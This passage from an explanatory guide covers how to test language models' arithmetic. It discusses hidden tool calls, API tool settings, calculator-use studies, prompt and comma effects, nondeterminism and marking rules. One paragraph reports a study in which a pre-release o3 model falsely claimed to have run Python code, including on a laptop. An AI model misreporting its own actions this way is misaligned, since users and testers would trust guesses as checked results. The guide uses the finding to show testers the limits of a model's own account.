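A model can only write text, so it needs other software to run a calculation. OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, divides the exchange into five steps. The programmer's software sends the model the problem and a list of tools. If the model uses one, it writes a call instead of an answer. In Willison's record, GPT-5's call was three lines of Python that stored the two numbers as a and b and multiplied them. A separate program then runs the code. The programmer's software adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its answer.

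When a language model uses a calculator or code interpreter, the tool does the multiplication. The model decides whether to call the tool, copies the numbers from the problem, and copies the result into the answer.

When programmers define a calculator function themselves, their own software runs it and can record every input and output. OpenAI runs the code interpreter on its own machines, in a container that OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes as a virtual computer sealed off from other systems. The whole exchange fits into one API request, and the tester depends on OpenAI's record of it.

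| Step | What a chatbot user usually sees | What an API user can log |
|---|---|---|
| The service offers tools | Nothing, or a switch in a menu | The list of tools in the request, and the input tokens it adds |
| The model writes a call | A brief label such as "Analyzing" | The exact code or expression |
| A separate program runs it | The same label | The container's ID and whether the run succeeded |
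| The result enters the model's text | Nothing, unless the user opens a panel | The output, though this field can be empty |
| The model writes the answer | The answer | The answer, to compare with the output |

*Class ResponseCodeInterpreterToolCall*, a reference page for OpenAI's Java library, lists the fields in the right-hand column. In Willison's record the output field was empty, so anyone who wants to check whether GPT-5 copied the result correctly has to run the three lines of code again.

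ChatGPT users may not see that a model ran code to get its answer. Coursera's *ChatGPT Code Interpreter* describes a "View analysis" button at the end of a reply, which opens the code, but a user who doesn't notice it sees only the answer. The model can also run code well before the reply begins. OpenAI (2025) explains in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that these models use Python during their chain of thought. ChatGPT shows users at most a summary of that chain of thought.

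### Errors in both directions

A hidden call credits the model with the calculator's work. Suppose that a calculator runs in a share c of all attempts, and that a share r of those attempts end in the right answer. The model alone gets a share p of the remaining attempts right. Then

measured accuracy = cr + (1 − c)p.

If a model alone is right 50% of the time, and a calculator runs unnoticed in 60% of attempts and always leads to the right answer, the measured accuracy is 80%. A tester who doesn't know how often the calculator ran can't work out the model's own accuracy from that 80%.

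Even with a log of tool calls, discarding the attempts that used a tool and scoring the rest can make the error worse, because the model may have called the tool on the hardest problems. Suppose half the problems are short and the model alone gets 99% of them right, while the other half are long and it gets 40% right. Its unaided accuracy is 69.5%. If it calls the calculator on every long problem, only the short problems are left to score, and the tester reports 99%. The tester has to switch the tool off before the test, because filtering the results afterwards can't recover the missing unaided attempts at the long problems.

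Models also claim to have run calculations that never happened. In April 2025 Transluce, a research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, a study of an early version of o3 that had no code tool. The model often claimed to have run Python anyway. In one conversation it claimed to have run the code on a laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models made such claims more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did. Users who believed these claims would trust a guess as though a computer had checked it, and testers would wrongly disqualify some correct answers as tool use.

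Bie and colleagues' addition test showed that even a model with a calculator can skip it or miscopy its result. chandlertsien (2025), in *Ask HN*, asked GPT-5 for 356181.267 × (12 + 572) / 2 − 6752, which is 103,998,177.964. GPT-5 first reasoned its way to a wrong answer and used Python only after chandlertsien told it to use an external calculator.

The formula above covers these failures too. The share r depends on whether the model sends the right calculation, with probability q, and copies the result correctly, with probability k, so r is roughly qk. Take a model that calls its calculator on 90% of problems, gets both the calculation and the copying right 99% of the time, and is right on 80% of the problems where it skips the call. Its accuracy is

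0.9 × 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 96.2%.

Nearly 4% of the answers are wrong, even though the calculator never makes a mistake. Slightly more than half of those errors come from the 10% of problems on which the model didn't use the calculator.

### Whether OpenAI's models always have Python

GPT models don't always have Python when used through the API, contrary to rybosworld's claim in the Hacker News dispute over multiplication. A model can use the code interpreter only if the programmer lists it in the request, as all the examples in OpenAI's guide do. The tool_choice setting then controls whether the model calls the listed tools. With "auto" it can call tools but doesn't have to, with "required" it must make at least one call, and with "none" it makes no calls even if the request lists tools.

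The value of tool_choice in a response can mislead. Willison's request to o1 listed no tools, but the response gave tool_choice as "auto", and a commenter called alganet suspected that o1 might be choosing from a larger pool of tools. The suspicion was reasonable, since a description of OpenAI's client software on LangChain's site gives "none" as the default when a request has no tools. Willison answered that "auto" was the default, then repeated the request with "none". A fuller copy of the thread on the site frontpage includes the second run, in which o1 got the same right answer. The empty list of tools and the absence of any tool call in the response are better evidence of whether o1 used a tool than the value of tool_choice.

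For ChatGPT, rybosworld was closer to the truth, because OpenAI decides which tools the product offers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT capabilities overview* explains that ChatGPT may use built-in tools depending on the user's subscription and settings. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT had a router, software that picked a model for each message. Willison's newsletter post *GPT-5* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the router considered whether the conversation needed tools. Two ChatGPT users could therefore type the same sum and get different models with different tools.

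Even in ChatGPT, users have at times been able to switch tools off. *FAQ topic*, a post on OpenAI's forum from around the end of 2024, describes toggles for individual capabilities in the personalization settings. It also says OpenAI was moving options to a different menu, so a tester has to look for the switch on the day of the test and record its setting.

Other companies make a similar distinction between the model and its tools. Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter* names two equivalents: Anthropic's code execution tool, which runs Python and Bash (a command language) in a container, and the Gemini API's code execution. Programmers add either tool to the request. Google Cloud's *Function calling reference* describes a mode called NONE, in which the model makes no function calls. But Google treats code execution as separate from the functions that programmers define, so a tester should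 leave code execution out of the request and not rely on NONE alone. In Mistral's chatbot, users have to turn on the code interpreter in a menu, as Mistral AI's *How do I use Code Interpreter to run Python code* explains.

### Checks that no tool ran

Asking the model whether it used a tool is the weakest check. Transluce's study shows that a model can claim to have used a tool even when it has none. The model may also lack the information, because some services remove the hidden reasoning from earlier turns before giving the model the next question.

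Telling the model not to use tools is a little better, since models follow most instructions. The wording can matter, so the instruction should call the code interpreter the "python tool", the name that OpenAI's guide says the model recognizes. But the tester still can't see whether the model complied. simianwords's prompt combined both checks, and readers still had to rely on the model's own account.

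Code and its output in the interface are strong evidence that a tool ran. A tool may also have run when no code appears, because the interface can leave the call out or reduce it to a phrase in a summary. If the model writes out its working, it is less likely to have used a tool, but it can also write plausible steps around a result it got from Python.

If the tester sends an API request with no tools enabled, the test doesn't depend on the model following an instruction not to use them. The tester keeps a copy of the request and checks that the full response contains only reasoning and text. The tester still has to assume that the company isn't secretly passing sums to an ordinary program inside its service.

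How much that possibility matters depends on how much one trusts the company. In QueensGambit's thread, a commenter called emp17344 refused to take OpenAI's word that its model had won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without tools, and argued that companies mislead people when it benefits them. Willison replied that researchers caught lying about such a result would be badly embarrassed, and that many care about honesty anyway. A company would also gain little by cheating at eight-digit multiplication, because a tester can run the same test on models that the company doesn't control.

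Running a model on one's own computer removes the provider. The tester downloads the weights (the numbers that make up the network), disconnects the computer from the internet, and checks that the software running the model has no tools attached. Willison did a version of this with gpt-oss-20b, a 12-gigabyte open model from OpenAI. Given the same multiplication as o1, it wrote out its working and answered 8,657,216,880,631,672. Willison compared the first and last few digits with the right answer and assumed the rest matched. Another commenter, rahimnathwani, noticed that one digit in the middle was wrong.

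In its working, the model wrote that 87,654,321 × 8 is 700,834,568, which is 400,000 too low. It later subtracted a total that included this figure, so its final answer was 400,000 too high. A calculator would not have made that error, so the wrong answer is better evidence that the model worked without a tool than a right answer would have been. rahimnathwani asked the same model three times and got two right answers.

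An offline test can't establish what a commercial model does, because the company doesn't release the model's weights. Open models also differ from one another. A commenter called photonthug ran a Qwen model offline for a total of about 45 minutes, and it never completed a large multiplication. It kept proposing a step-by-step method, rejecting it as tedious and looking for a shortcut.

### Token counts and flat accuracy

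When a tester can't use the stronger checks, the length of a reply can hint at whether the model used a tool. Willison's o1 request produced 2,357 output tokens, of which 1,664 were hidden reasoning, while GPT-5 with Python produced 140. Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, and a model that writes them out needs at least hundreds of tokens, whereas the Python code hardly gets longer as the numbers grow.

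An input token count far above the length of the prompt is also a reason to suspect that the service has offered the model a tool. GPT-5's request used 777 input tokens, although Willison's question was the same short line. He guessed that the rest came from a hidden description of the Python tool. According to OpenAI's guide, the service inserts function descriptions into the model's instructions and bills them as input, which supports his guess.

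Willison compared two different models, with one run each, so the gap between 2,357 and 140 doesn't measure how much Python saves. A short output is also equally consistent with a direct answer and a tool call. The two are easier to tell apart on long numbers, because models rarely get those right without writing out the steps. For example, Balter and colleagues' curve for GPT-5.4 predicts that the model gets fewer than 1% of five-digit products right. If a model answers dozens of random eight-digit products correctly in a few tokens each, it probably used a tool.

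Accuracy that stays flat as numbers lengthen is another sign. If a model multiplies by hand and has the same small chance e of an error at each digit product, its accuracy on two d-digit numbers is

(1 − e)^(d²).

To multiply two d-digit numbers with a calculator, the model only has to copy 2d digits into the call and about 2d digits out of the result. Its accuracy therefore falls with d instead of d². The table compares two models that both get 99% of five-digit products right.

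| Digits in each number | Written multiplication | Calculator, with copying errors only |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| 20 | 85.1% | 96.1% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 92.3% |

A test would need hundreds of ten-digit problems to tell these two models apart, but only a few dozen 40-digit problems. The sign is less useful for very reliable models. One that gets 99.99% of five-digit products right by hand would still get 99.8% right at 20 digits, and almost no test would detect that drop. A tester who sees no decline should keep trying longer numbers before concluding that the model is using a calculator.

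### Scores with Python and scores without

Many published results include one score with tools and one without. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. When OpenAI announced o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that o4-mini solved 92.7% of the 2025 AIME problems without tools and 99.5% with Python. The figures for o3 were 88.9% and 98.4%. OpenAI warned against comparing the Python scores with those of models that had no tools.

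Python cut o4-mini's error rate on AIME problems from 7.3% to 0.5%, but not only by fixing its arithmetic. AIME answers lie in a small range and many of the problems ask for a count, so a short program can sometimes try every possibility and avoid the argument that a student would have to find. Python changes the skills being tested from reasoning and calculating in writing to turning a problem into a program and using the result, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure arithmetic alone.

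OpenAI's *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school word problems, and gave the models it tested a calculator. The team trained the models on solutions in which special marks surrounded each calculation, such as 48/2 = 24. When a model later wrote an equals sign inside such marks, software calculated the result and inserted it in place of the model's own answer. The model still had to decide to divide 48 by 2, so the score measured whether it understood the story. Anyone who compares those scores with later ones from models without a calculator will underestimate how much the models' own arithmetic has improved.

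A company that will give its chatbot a calculator needs to test the chatbot with one. A test without the calculator would overstate errors in long multiplication and miss errors that occur when the chatbot fails to call the calculator or copies numbers incorrectly.

Tools can also save money. Willison calculated that o1's multiplication cost about 14 cents and GPT-5's about a quarter of a cent, and QueensGambit concluded that tools cut costs by orders of magnitude. Much of that difference comes from GPT-5's lower price per token. At o1's prices, GPT-5's tokens would have cost about 2 cents, a seventh as much as o1's. Neither GPT-5 figure includes the container, which Real Python prices at 3 cents per session. One session can handle many problems, so the fee matters for a single multiplication but very little for a long list.

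### When models call a calculator

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, measured how well models decide whether to use a tool. They gave seven models the same problems with no tool, with an instruction to use the tool every time, and with a free choice. They did this with web search and with a calculator. The calculator ran on the researchers' own computers and always gave the same output for the same input.

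The calculator problems came in three sets. The first had 1,000 products of several short numbers, such as 635 × 270 × 229 × 850 × 13. The second had 1,000 numbers to square, each 4 to 40 digits long, with an average of 22. The third, GSM-Hard, has 1,319 word problems in the style of GSM8K, with the small numbers replaced by large ones. In one problem, a robe takes 2,287,720 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white.

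In their terms, a problem needs the tool if the model gets it wrong alone. The tool's utility on a problem x is the change in score,

Δ(x) = score with the tool − score without it.

When answers are marked only right or wrong, Δ is 1 if the calculator changes a wrong answer to a right one, −1 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise. The average of Δ is therefore the share of answers the calculator corrected minus the share it made wrong. The table gives accuracy without the calculator and then with it on every problem, for five of the seven models.

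| Model | Products of short numbers | Large squares | Word problems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 99% → 100% | 81% → 100% | 72% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90% → 100% | 11% → 100% | 66% → 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 59% → 55% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 31% → 29% | 0% → 66% | 52% → 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 18% → 2% |

The results for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma show how much a hidden calculator could distort a test. Both models fail at nearly all of the large squares without a calculator but appear perfect with one, and their accuracy is then as flat as the table of copying errors would suggest. A tester who saw only the right-hand figures would rank them equal to GPT-5.5.

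The opposite happened with Llama. With the calculator, it corrected 10 of its wrong answers to the word problems but got 219 wrong that it had answered correctly without it. When multiplying short numbers, it got 166 wrong that it had previously got right, and corrected none. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how Llama handled the tool or its output, since other models got perfect scores with the same calculator. A test with tools would therefore greatly understate how much arithmetic Llama can do alone, although it can't do much.

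The calculator gave no model much help on the word problems, and six of the seven did worse with it. GPT-5.5 answered each problem with and without the calculator, and at least one of the two answers was right on only 76% of the problems. It failed both times on the other 24%, so arithmetic is unlikely to be the main cause of those failures. The model may have misread the problems, and replacing small numbers with random large ones can also make a sensible story confusing.

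When calculator use was optional, the models used it very differently. GPT-5.5 called the calculator on 66% of the products of short numbers, although it needed help with only about 1% of them. Most of those calls were unnecessary but harmless. Mistral did itself more harm by skipping calls it needed. The calculator would have corrected its answers for 656 of 1,000 squares, but Mistral didn't call it for 305 of those, so its accuracy was 35% when it could have been 66%. Across all 1,000 squares, it also made 204 calls that didn't help.

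Wu and colleagues also asked the models whether they needed help, using three different wordings. The answers changed with the wording and poorly predicted what the models then did. GPT-5.5 sometimes called the calculator after answering that it needed no help. For most of the open models, a small classifier based on the model's internal activity predicted the need for help more accurately than the model's own answer did. Using that classifier to decide when to call the calculator raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on the word problems only from 65% to 67% and lowered Mistral's from 51% to 43%. This is because a model that needs help doesn't always use it well.

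Wu and colleagues limited every reply to 512 tokens, which affects how far these figures apply to other tests. They warn that the limit may understate the value of tools for models that could reason at greater length, but for plain multiplication it probably overstated that value. Squaring a 22-digit number by hand takes 484 single-digit products, which the models had little room to write out. Their scores without a calculator might rise with a higher limit.

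The limit also makes GPT-5.5's 81% on the squares surprising, and a reader might suspect that the model used a hidden calculator. It could instead have saved space by working in groups of three digits. A 22-digit number has eight such groups, so squaring it takes only 36 different products. A short reply to a long multiplication is a reason to check the log, but it doesn't prove that a tool ran.

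## Instructions, written working and marking

Even with every tool switched off, the same model can score very differently depending on whether reasoning is enabled. Colin Fraser gave GPT-4o sums of two whole numbers and told it to answer in words, with no other text. He tested 30 random pairs for every combination of lengths from 1 to 13 digits, or 5,070 sums. More than two years later, Willison (2026) reran the test on his own computer with an open model, Qwen3.8-27B. With reasoning disabled, the model got 1,195 of the 5,070 sums right, or 23.6%. With reasoning enabled, it got 167 out of 169 right.

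Willison used only one sum for each combination of lengths in the second run, because reasoning took much longer. Even so, the exact 95% interval for 167 out of 169 starts at about 96%, so chance can't explain the gap. One of the two errors was in adding a 2-digit number to an 8-digit one. Most of the sums the model got right were harder than that, so the error looks more like an occasional mistake than a limit on the length of numbers it can add.

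### How far a model gets without written working

A language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, because every token passes through the same number of layers. Writing out its working lets the model record a partial result and start the next step from there. If it must answer at once, it can use only the calculation it does while reading the problem and in the few passes that produce the digits.

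In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt measured how well recent models do under that restriction. His arithmetic problems were nested expressions such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − …), with five to seven operations on integers from −99 to 99. He also tried putting ten copies of the same problem in the prompt. The table gives accuracy on 600 problems.

| Model | Problem printed once | Problem printed ten times |
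|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.8% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7% | 13.5% |

The extra copies contain no new information, yet they raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 13 points. Meaningless filler can also help. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45% normally and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. A reader asked whether the longer prompt had just signalled that a correct answer mattered. Greenblatt then kept the sentence announcing the filler but removed the filler itself, and the score was 45.8%. The extra tokens seem to help by giving the model more places to calculate, although they can't increase the number of sequential steps its layers allow. Filler doesn't reliably help every model. Counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on the arithmetic problems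 from 53.2% to 31.8%.

With up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems, twice its score when answering directly. These problems need some algebra as well as arithmetic, so the gain isn't purely in calculation.

Greenblatt took several steps to keep the models from reasoning. He ended his instructions with "No explanation, no words, no reasoning, just the number" and put ten solved examples before each problem. For Anthropic's models, he also wrote the first word of the reply, "Answer:", so that the model had to continue from there. The other models didn't support this, so he put the word at the end of the prompt.

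An instruction alone is weaker, because a model can obey "Write just the answer" after thousands of tokens of hidden working. Bie and colleagues used that wording and describe the models they tested as frontier reasoning models, so their scores may not be scores for direct answers.

The API gives a tester more control over reasoning than a chatbot does. Some models accept a reasoning effort of "none", and the response usually reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. If that count isn't zero, the test didn't measure direct answers. Chatbots generally don't show users this count.

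Each level of effort above "none" is a separate condition, and the tester should report it beside the score, along with the limit on output length. A limit that is ample for short problems can cut off every attempt at long ones, and the resulting drop in accuracy would look like a failure of arithmetic. The tester can avoid this by trying a few of the longest problems first and setting the limit well above the longest reply.

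### A small network that could not learn to multiply

The difference between direct answers and written working also explains the results of a widely reported study. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to multiply two 4-digit numbers. Transformers are the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. The ones in the study had two layers, whereas large models have dozens, and were trained only on 80,800 multiplication problems.

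To follow the experiment, number the digits of each operand from the right, starting at 0. The running sum for position k adds up every product of two digits whose positions total k, plus the carry from the position before:

running sum at k = Σ aᵢbⱼ (for i + j = k) + carry.

At each position, the last digit of the running sum goes into the answer, and the rest carries over. For 12 × 34, position 0 has 2 × 4 = 8. Position 1 has 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the model should write 0 and carry 1. Position 2 has 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408. In a 4-digit multiplication, position 3 combines four products with a carry that depends on six others, so the digits in the middle of the answer are the hardest.

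Bai and colleagues first trained a two-layer network in the standard way, on problems and answers. It got about 1% of the answers right, as did a 12-layer network. Both learned the digits at the two ends of the answer but never the middle ones. Another two-layer network saw written steps during training, and the researchers removed a few more of them at each stage until only the problem and the answer remained. It got 100% of the test problems right. Finally, they trained a two-layer network on problems and answers alone, but added a training objective that rewarded it for representing the running sum at each position. It got 99% right.

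In a story titled *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, the University of Chicago's news office reported that even state-of-the-art systems fail at 4-digit multiplication. The experiment doesn't support that, because the researchers didn't train or test a powerful AI, and their networks had to answer directly, without writing anything down. The paper itself notes that some recent commercial models do solve such problems, perhaps with tools. One of the researchers, Yuntian Deng, had reported the year before that o1 began to struggle only above nine digits.

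The paper's framing encouraged the headline. Its abstract begins by claiming that language models still fail at multi-digit multiplication, and its introduction cites older models such as GPT-4 as evidence. But the news story also blamed the failure on an architecture that cannot store intermediate results, when the successful network had essentially the same architecture as the failed one and only the training had changed. Bai and colleagues' narrower but still interesting finding is that ordinary training can fail to teach a network a task that the same network is able to learn.

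*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that the difficulty networks have with multiplication comes from writing the digits in a single line and isn't inherent. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, where each step needs only neighbouring cells, a network with 321 parameters is enough. Chatbots have to read and write numbers in a line, so this doesn't predict how well they will multiply, but it suggests that layout can matter as much as size.

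### Commas, words and plus signs

A chatbot user can change the layout of a number by typing commas in it. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 90 addition problems, using numbers with 7 to 9 digits, once without commas and once with them. With commas, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

Both models, like GPT-5, read digits in groups of three from the left. Without commas, the sum 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536 breaks up like this:

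830 | 208 | 0 plus 352 | 945 | 6 makes 118 | 315 | 36.

The operands have seven digits and the answer has eight, so the groups in the answer don't line up with the groups above them. Commas force the split to run from the right:

8 | 302 | 080 plus 3 | 529 | 456 makes 11 | 831 | 536.

In a larger set of problems, GPT-3.5 got only 8.25% right when the numbers were written without commas and the answer had more digits than either operand. In its wrong answers, the first three digits were always right and the fourth was nearly always wrong.

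Singh and Strouse also ruled out two other explanations for the improvement. It wasn't due to familiarity with commas, because spaces, dollar signs and hash signs in the same places worked about as well. It wasn't due to the extra tokens either, because separators that kept the left-to-right groups didn't help. When the model first rewrote the problem with commas and then answered, it recovered almost all of the lost accuracy.

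Fraser's sums show a similar pattern. The table gives accuracy when both numbers had the same length, with 30 sums behind each figure.

| Digits in each number | GPT-4o | Qwen3.8-27B, no reasoning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 73% | 53% |
| 6 | 97% | 47% |
| 7 | 23% | 13% |
| 8 | 13% | 13% |
| 9 | 97% | 7% |
| 10 | 0% | 13% |
| 11 | 0% | 0% |
| 12 | 63% | 0% |

GPT-4o did far better with nine digits than with seven. English number names group digits in threes from the right, as in "twelve million, three hundred thousand", but GPT-4o's tokens group them in threes from the left. The two groupings match only when the number of digits is a multiple of three, which is probably why its performance peaks at 6, 9 and 12 digits. The Qwen model's performance has no such peaks.

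Smaller changes can also matter. In *Notes on Arithmetic in GPT-4*, Loeber found that the model did much better when asked for the "sum of" several numbers than when the numbers had plus signs between them. Loeber had expected it to do worse.

The particular models in these results are now outdated. Singh and Strouse saw the effect shrink in GPT-4 and grow again in GPT-4 Turbo, so it may come and go with new versions. GPT-5's better scores at multiples of three suggest that it hasn't vanished. A tester should write numbers the way the eventual users will. If their software exports figures without commas, the test should omit commas too. If both forms are common, running the same problems in both takes little extra work and gives a paired comparison.

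A chatbot's company also puts its own instructions before the user's message. The company might ask for short replies, which would discourage written working, and it can change the instructions without notice. Singh and Strouse tried several such instructions through the API and found little difference, but they controlled the wording. A person typing into a chatbot can only record the date and test the product as it is.

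### How much help a prompt may give

In 2023 many people tried to use prompts to get GPT-4 to multiply correctly. When it answered directly, it made mistakes like one in *Language and Capabilities*, where it gave 634,014 for 723 × 878. The right answer is 634,794, so the first three-digit token was right and the second was wrong.

In *ChatGPT (4) can do 3-digit multiplication*, Bob Carpenter tried teaching GPT-4 to multiply as one might teach a child. His prompt contained the multiplication table up to 9 × 9 and worked examples that split each number into hundreds, tens and units. GPT-4 then multiplied 423 by 567 correctly. With two 4-digit numbers, it split them correctly and worked out the 16 partial products, but it couldn't add them up. Carpenter had meant to include "but not 4-digit multiplication" in his title, but he took it out when he realised he had shown only that his own prompt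 didn't work.

*GPT-4 Multiplication Competition* (2023) was a contest to find the shortest prompt that would get GPT-4 to multiply 6-digit numbers with more than 75% accuracy. The organiser noted that GPT-4 could explain advanced multiplication methods, and even write correct code for them, but didn't use them when given a multiplication problem. The length of the winning prompt would indicate how much prodding it needed. One commenter compared the effort to eating soup with a fork and suggested making a more suitable tool.

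Bie and colleagues, by contrast, tried several prompts for their additions, found none that did significantly better, and argued that an intelligent system shouldn't depend much on the form of a question whose intent is clear. That is a reasonable standard for a product, because people who need a sum don't want to search for a prompt that works.

Failure with a single prompt format is a poor basis for concluding that a model can't do something. GPT-3.5 needed commas, though it shouldn't have, and a tester who left them out would have underestimated what it could do. Anyone who claims that a model can't do a task therefore has to look for its best performance, with written working, a generous output limit and more than one format. Anyone who claims that a model is reliable should use ordinary wording and report the worst result as well as the average. Sato's five prompts served that purpose,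 and they also reversed the ranking of two models.

Searching for the best prompt biases the measured accuracy upward. Suppose ten wordings all give a true accuracy of 80%, and a tester tries each on its own set of 100 problems. Each score has a standard error of 4 points, so the highest of the ten will average about 86%, with the extra 6 points due to luck. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the prompt on one set of problems and measuring accuracy on new ones. When comparing models, the tester should also spend the same effort on each model's prompt, or the favoured model may win partly because its prompt was better.

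Anand's *Emotion Prompts Don't Help. Reasoning Does* tested ten additions to a plain multiplication prompt on 40 models, including flattery, a promised $500, insults and a plea that the writer's life depended on the answer. The emotional plea lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, with a p-value of 1.2%, meaning that a difference at least that large would arise by chance 1.2% of the time if the wording had no effect. With ten wordings, the chance of at least one such result is roughly 11% even if none of them has an effect. "Think step by step" raised accuracy by 3.5 points overall, with a p-value of about 6%, and by 17 to 20 points on problems of 4 to 7 digits. Written working should help most on these problems, since models can often do shorter ones without it. The results suggest that giving a model room to work is useful and that threats and bribes are not.

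A prompt can also give so much help that it changes what the test shows. Carpenter's prompt supplied the method, so GPT-4's success showed that it could follow a given procedure. A tester who also wants to know whether a model can choose a method should leave the method out of the prompt. Solved examples that show only the format of the answer are less of a problem, provided the tester reports them.

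### Identical prompts at temperature zero

A model can give different replies to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

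The rounding errors behind this depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers. A machine that keeps only three significant digits would compute (1,230 + 4) + 4 as 1,230, because it rounds away each 4 in turn. But it would compute 1,230 + (4 + 4) as 1,240, because it rounds 1,238 up. Real chips keep many more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last ones, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

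A model can answer the same question differently because the order in which the chip adds numbers changes with the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which the tester can neither see nor control. Another common explanation is that the many parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disagree, because repeating the same matrix calculation on the same data gives exactly the same result every time.

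When Thinking Machines replaced the relevant parts of the software with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies matched. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built on this work to offer repeatable output in SGLang, a program for running open models. A tester who needs to reproduce every reply can use such software, but customers of a commercial API depend on what the company runs.

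A near-tie between tokens is less likely in a direct answer of seven tokens than in written working, which may run to thousands. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, where a rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the reasoning. The changed reasoning may still reach the same answer, and the only way to know how often it doesn't is to repeat some of the problems, even at temperature 0.

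### Marking the replies

The hard part of marking arithmetic is finding the model's answer in its reply, since each problem has only one right answer. Bie and colleagues removed all commas, picked out the string of digits closest to the right answer, and counted the reply as correct if that string matched exactly. Fraser took the last number in the reply in an earlier test of ChatGPT, which used 500 pairs of numbers, four operations and 20 attempts at each problem. The strictest rule would require the reply to be the number and nothing else.

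These rules can disagree about the same reply. In the table the right answer is 1234, and both of the looser rules ignore commas.

| Reply | Whole reply | Last number | Any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | right | right | right |
| 1,234 | wrong | right | right |
| The answer is 1234. | wrong | right | right |
| 1234, which I checked in 2 ways. | wrong | wrong | right |
| Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999. | wrong | wrong | right |
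| 1 234 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

The whole-reply rule tests formatting as well as arithmetic, since it rejects "1,234", a correct answer in the wrong format. The any-number rule is fairly safe for short replies but unreliable with written working, where a model may reach the right number and then give a different final answer. It also works better for adding positive numbers than for other problems, because a search for strings of digits would accept 19 when the right answer is −19. The last-number rule fails when the model follows its answer with a remark containing another number. None of the three accepts a space as a thousands separator, although this is standard in many countries.

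A better method is to ask the model to put its answer on a final line with a fixed label, and to have the marking program read only that line. The program can then remove commas and spaces between groups of three digits, keep any minus sign, and check that the result exactly matches the right answer. If the line is missing or contains two numbers, a person should check the reply. Decimals need a stated convention, because "1,234" means a little more than one in much of Europe. The tester should also read a sample of the replies marked wrong, since faults in marking software are common. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that widely used open-source evaluation software significantly understated models' performance on GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems.

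Some replies contain no exact answer because the model reaches the output limit, declines to calculate, or gives only an estimate such as "about 4 × 10²⁰". Suppose that out of 100 replies, 90 are right, 4 are wrong and 6 stop at the limit. Accuracy is 90% if the unfinished replies count as failures and 95.7% if they are left out. The right main figure to report is 90%, since leaving out unfinished replies favours models that reach the limit on the hardest problems. Marking the last number in a reply as its answer is especially misleading here, since in an unfinished reply that number may be a partial product.

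Reporting wrong answers and missing ones separately is still useful, because an accountant would much rather see a refusal than a plausible false total. Network failures belong in neither group. They don't depend on the problem, so the tester can resend those requests.

Exact marking treats a slip in one digit and a wild guess alike. Relative error separates them:

relative error = |reply − right answer| / |right answer|.

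The table applies it to four wrong answers from earlier examples.

| Problem | Reply | Relative error |
|---|---:|---:|
| 87,654,321 × 98,765,432 | 8,657,216,880,631,672 | 0.000000005% |
| 723 × 878 | 634,014 | 0.12% |
| 127 × 82 | 10,314 | 0.96% |
| 63,157,997,633 × 6,311,490,009 | 3,965,689,999,999,999,999,999 | 895% |

The first reply would be good enough for almost any engineering estimate, and the last would be useless. All four would be wrong on an invoice, so testers should report relative error alongside accuracy, never instead of it. Fraser learned this after posting results that looked misleadingly good to anyone who wanted exact answers, and he then posted a chart of exact matches.

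Relative error also depends on the size of the right answer. If the right answer to a subtraction is 1, a reply of 2 is 100% out, while an error of one unit in a large product is close to 0%. Bie and colleagues saw some replies thousands of digits long, and one of those would swamp every other result in the mean, so the median is a safer summary.

Another possible measure is the share of correct digits, but it can make a model look much better than it is. Bai and colleagues' failed network got about 81% of the digits right but only about 1% of the answers completely right, because nearly every answer had at least one wrong digit in the middle. If errors had fallen independently on the eight digits of each answer, about 18% of the answers would have been completely right.

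### When the answer key is wrong

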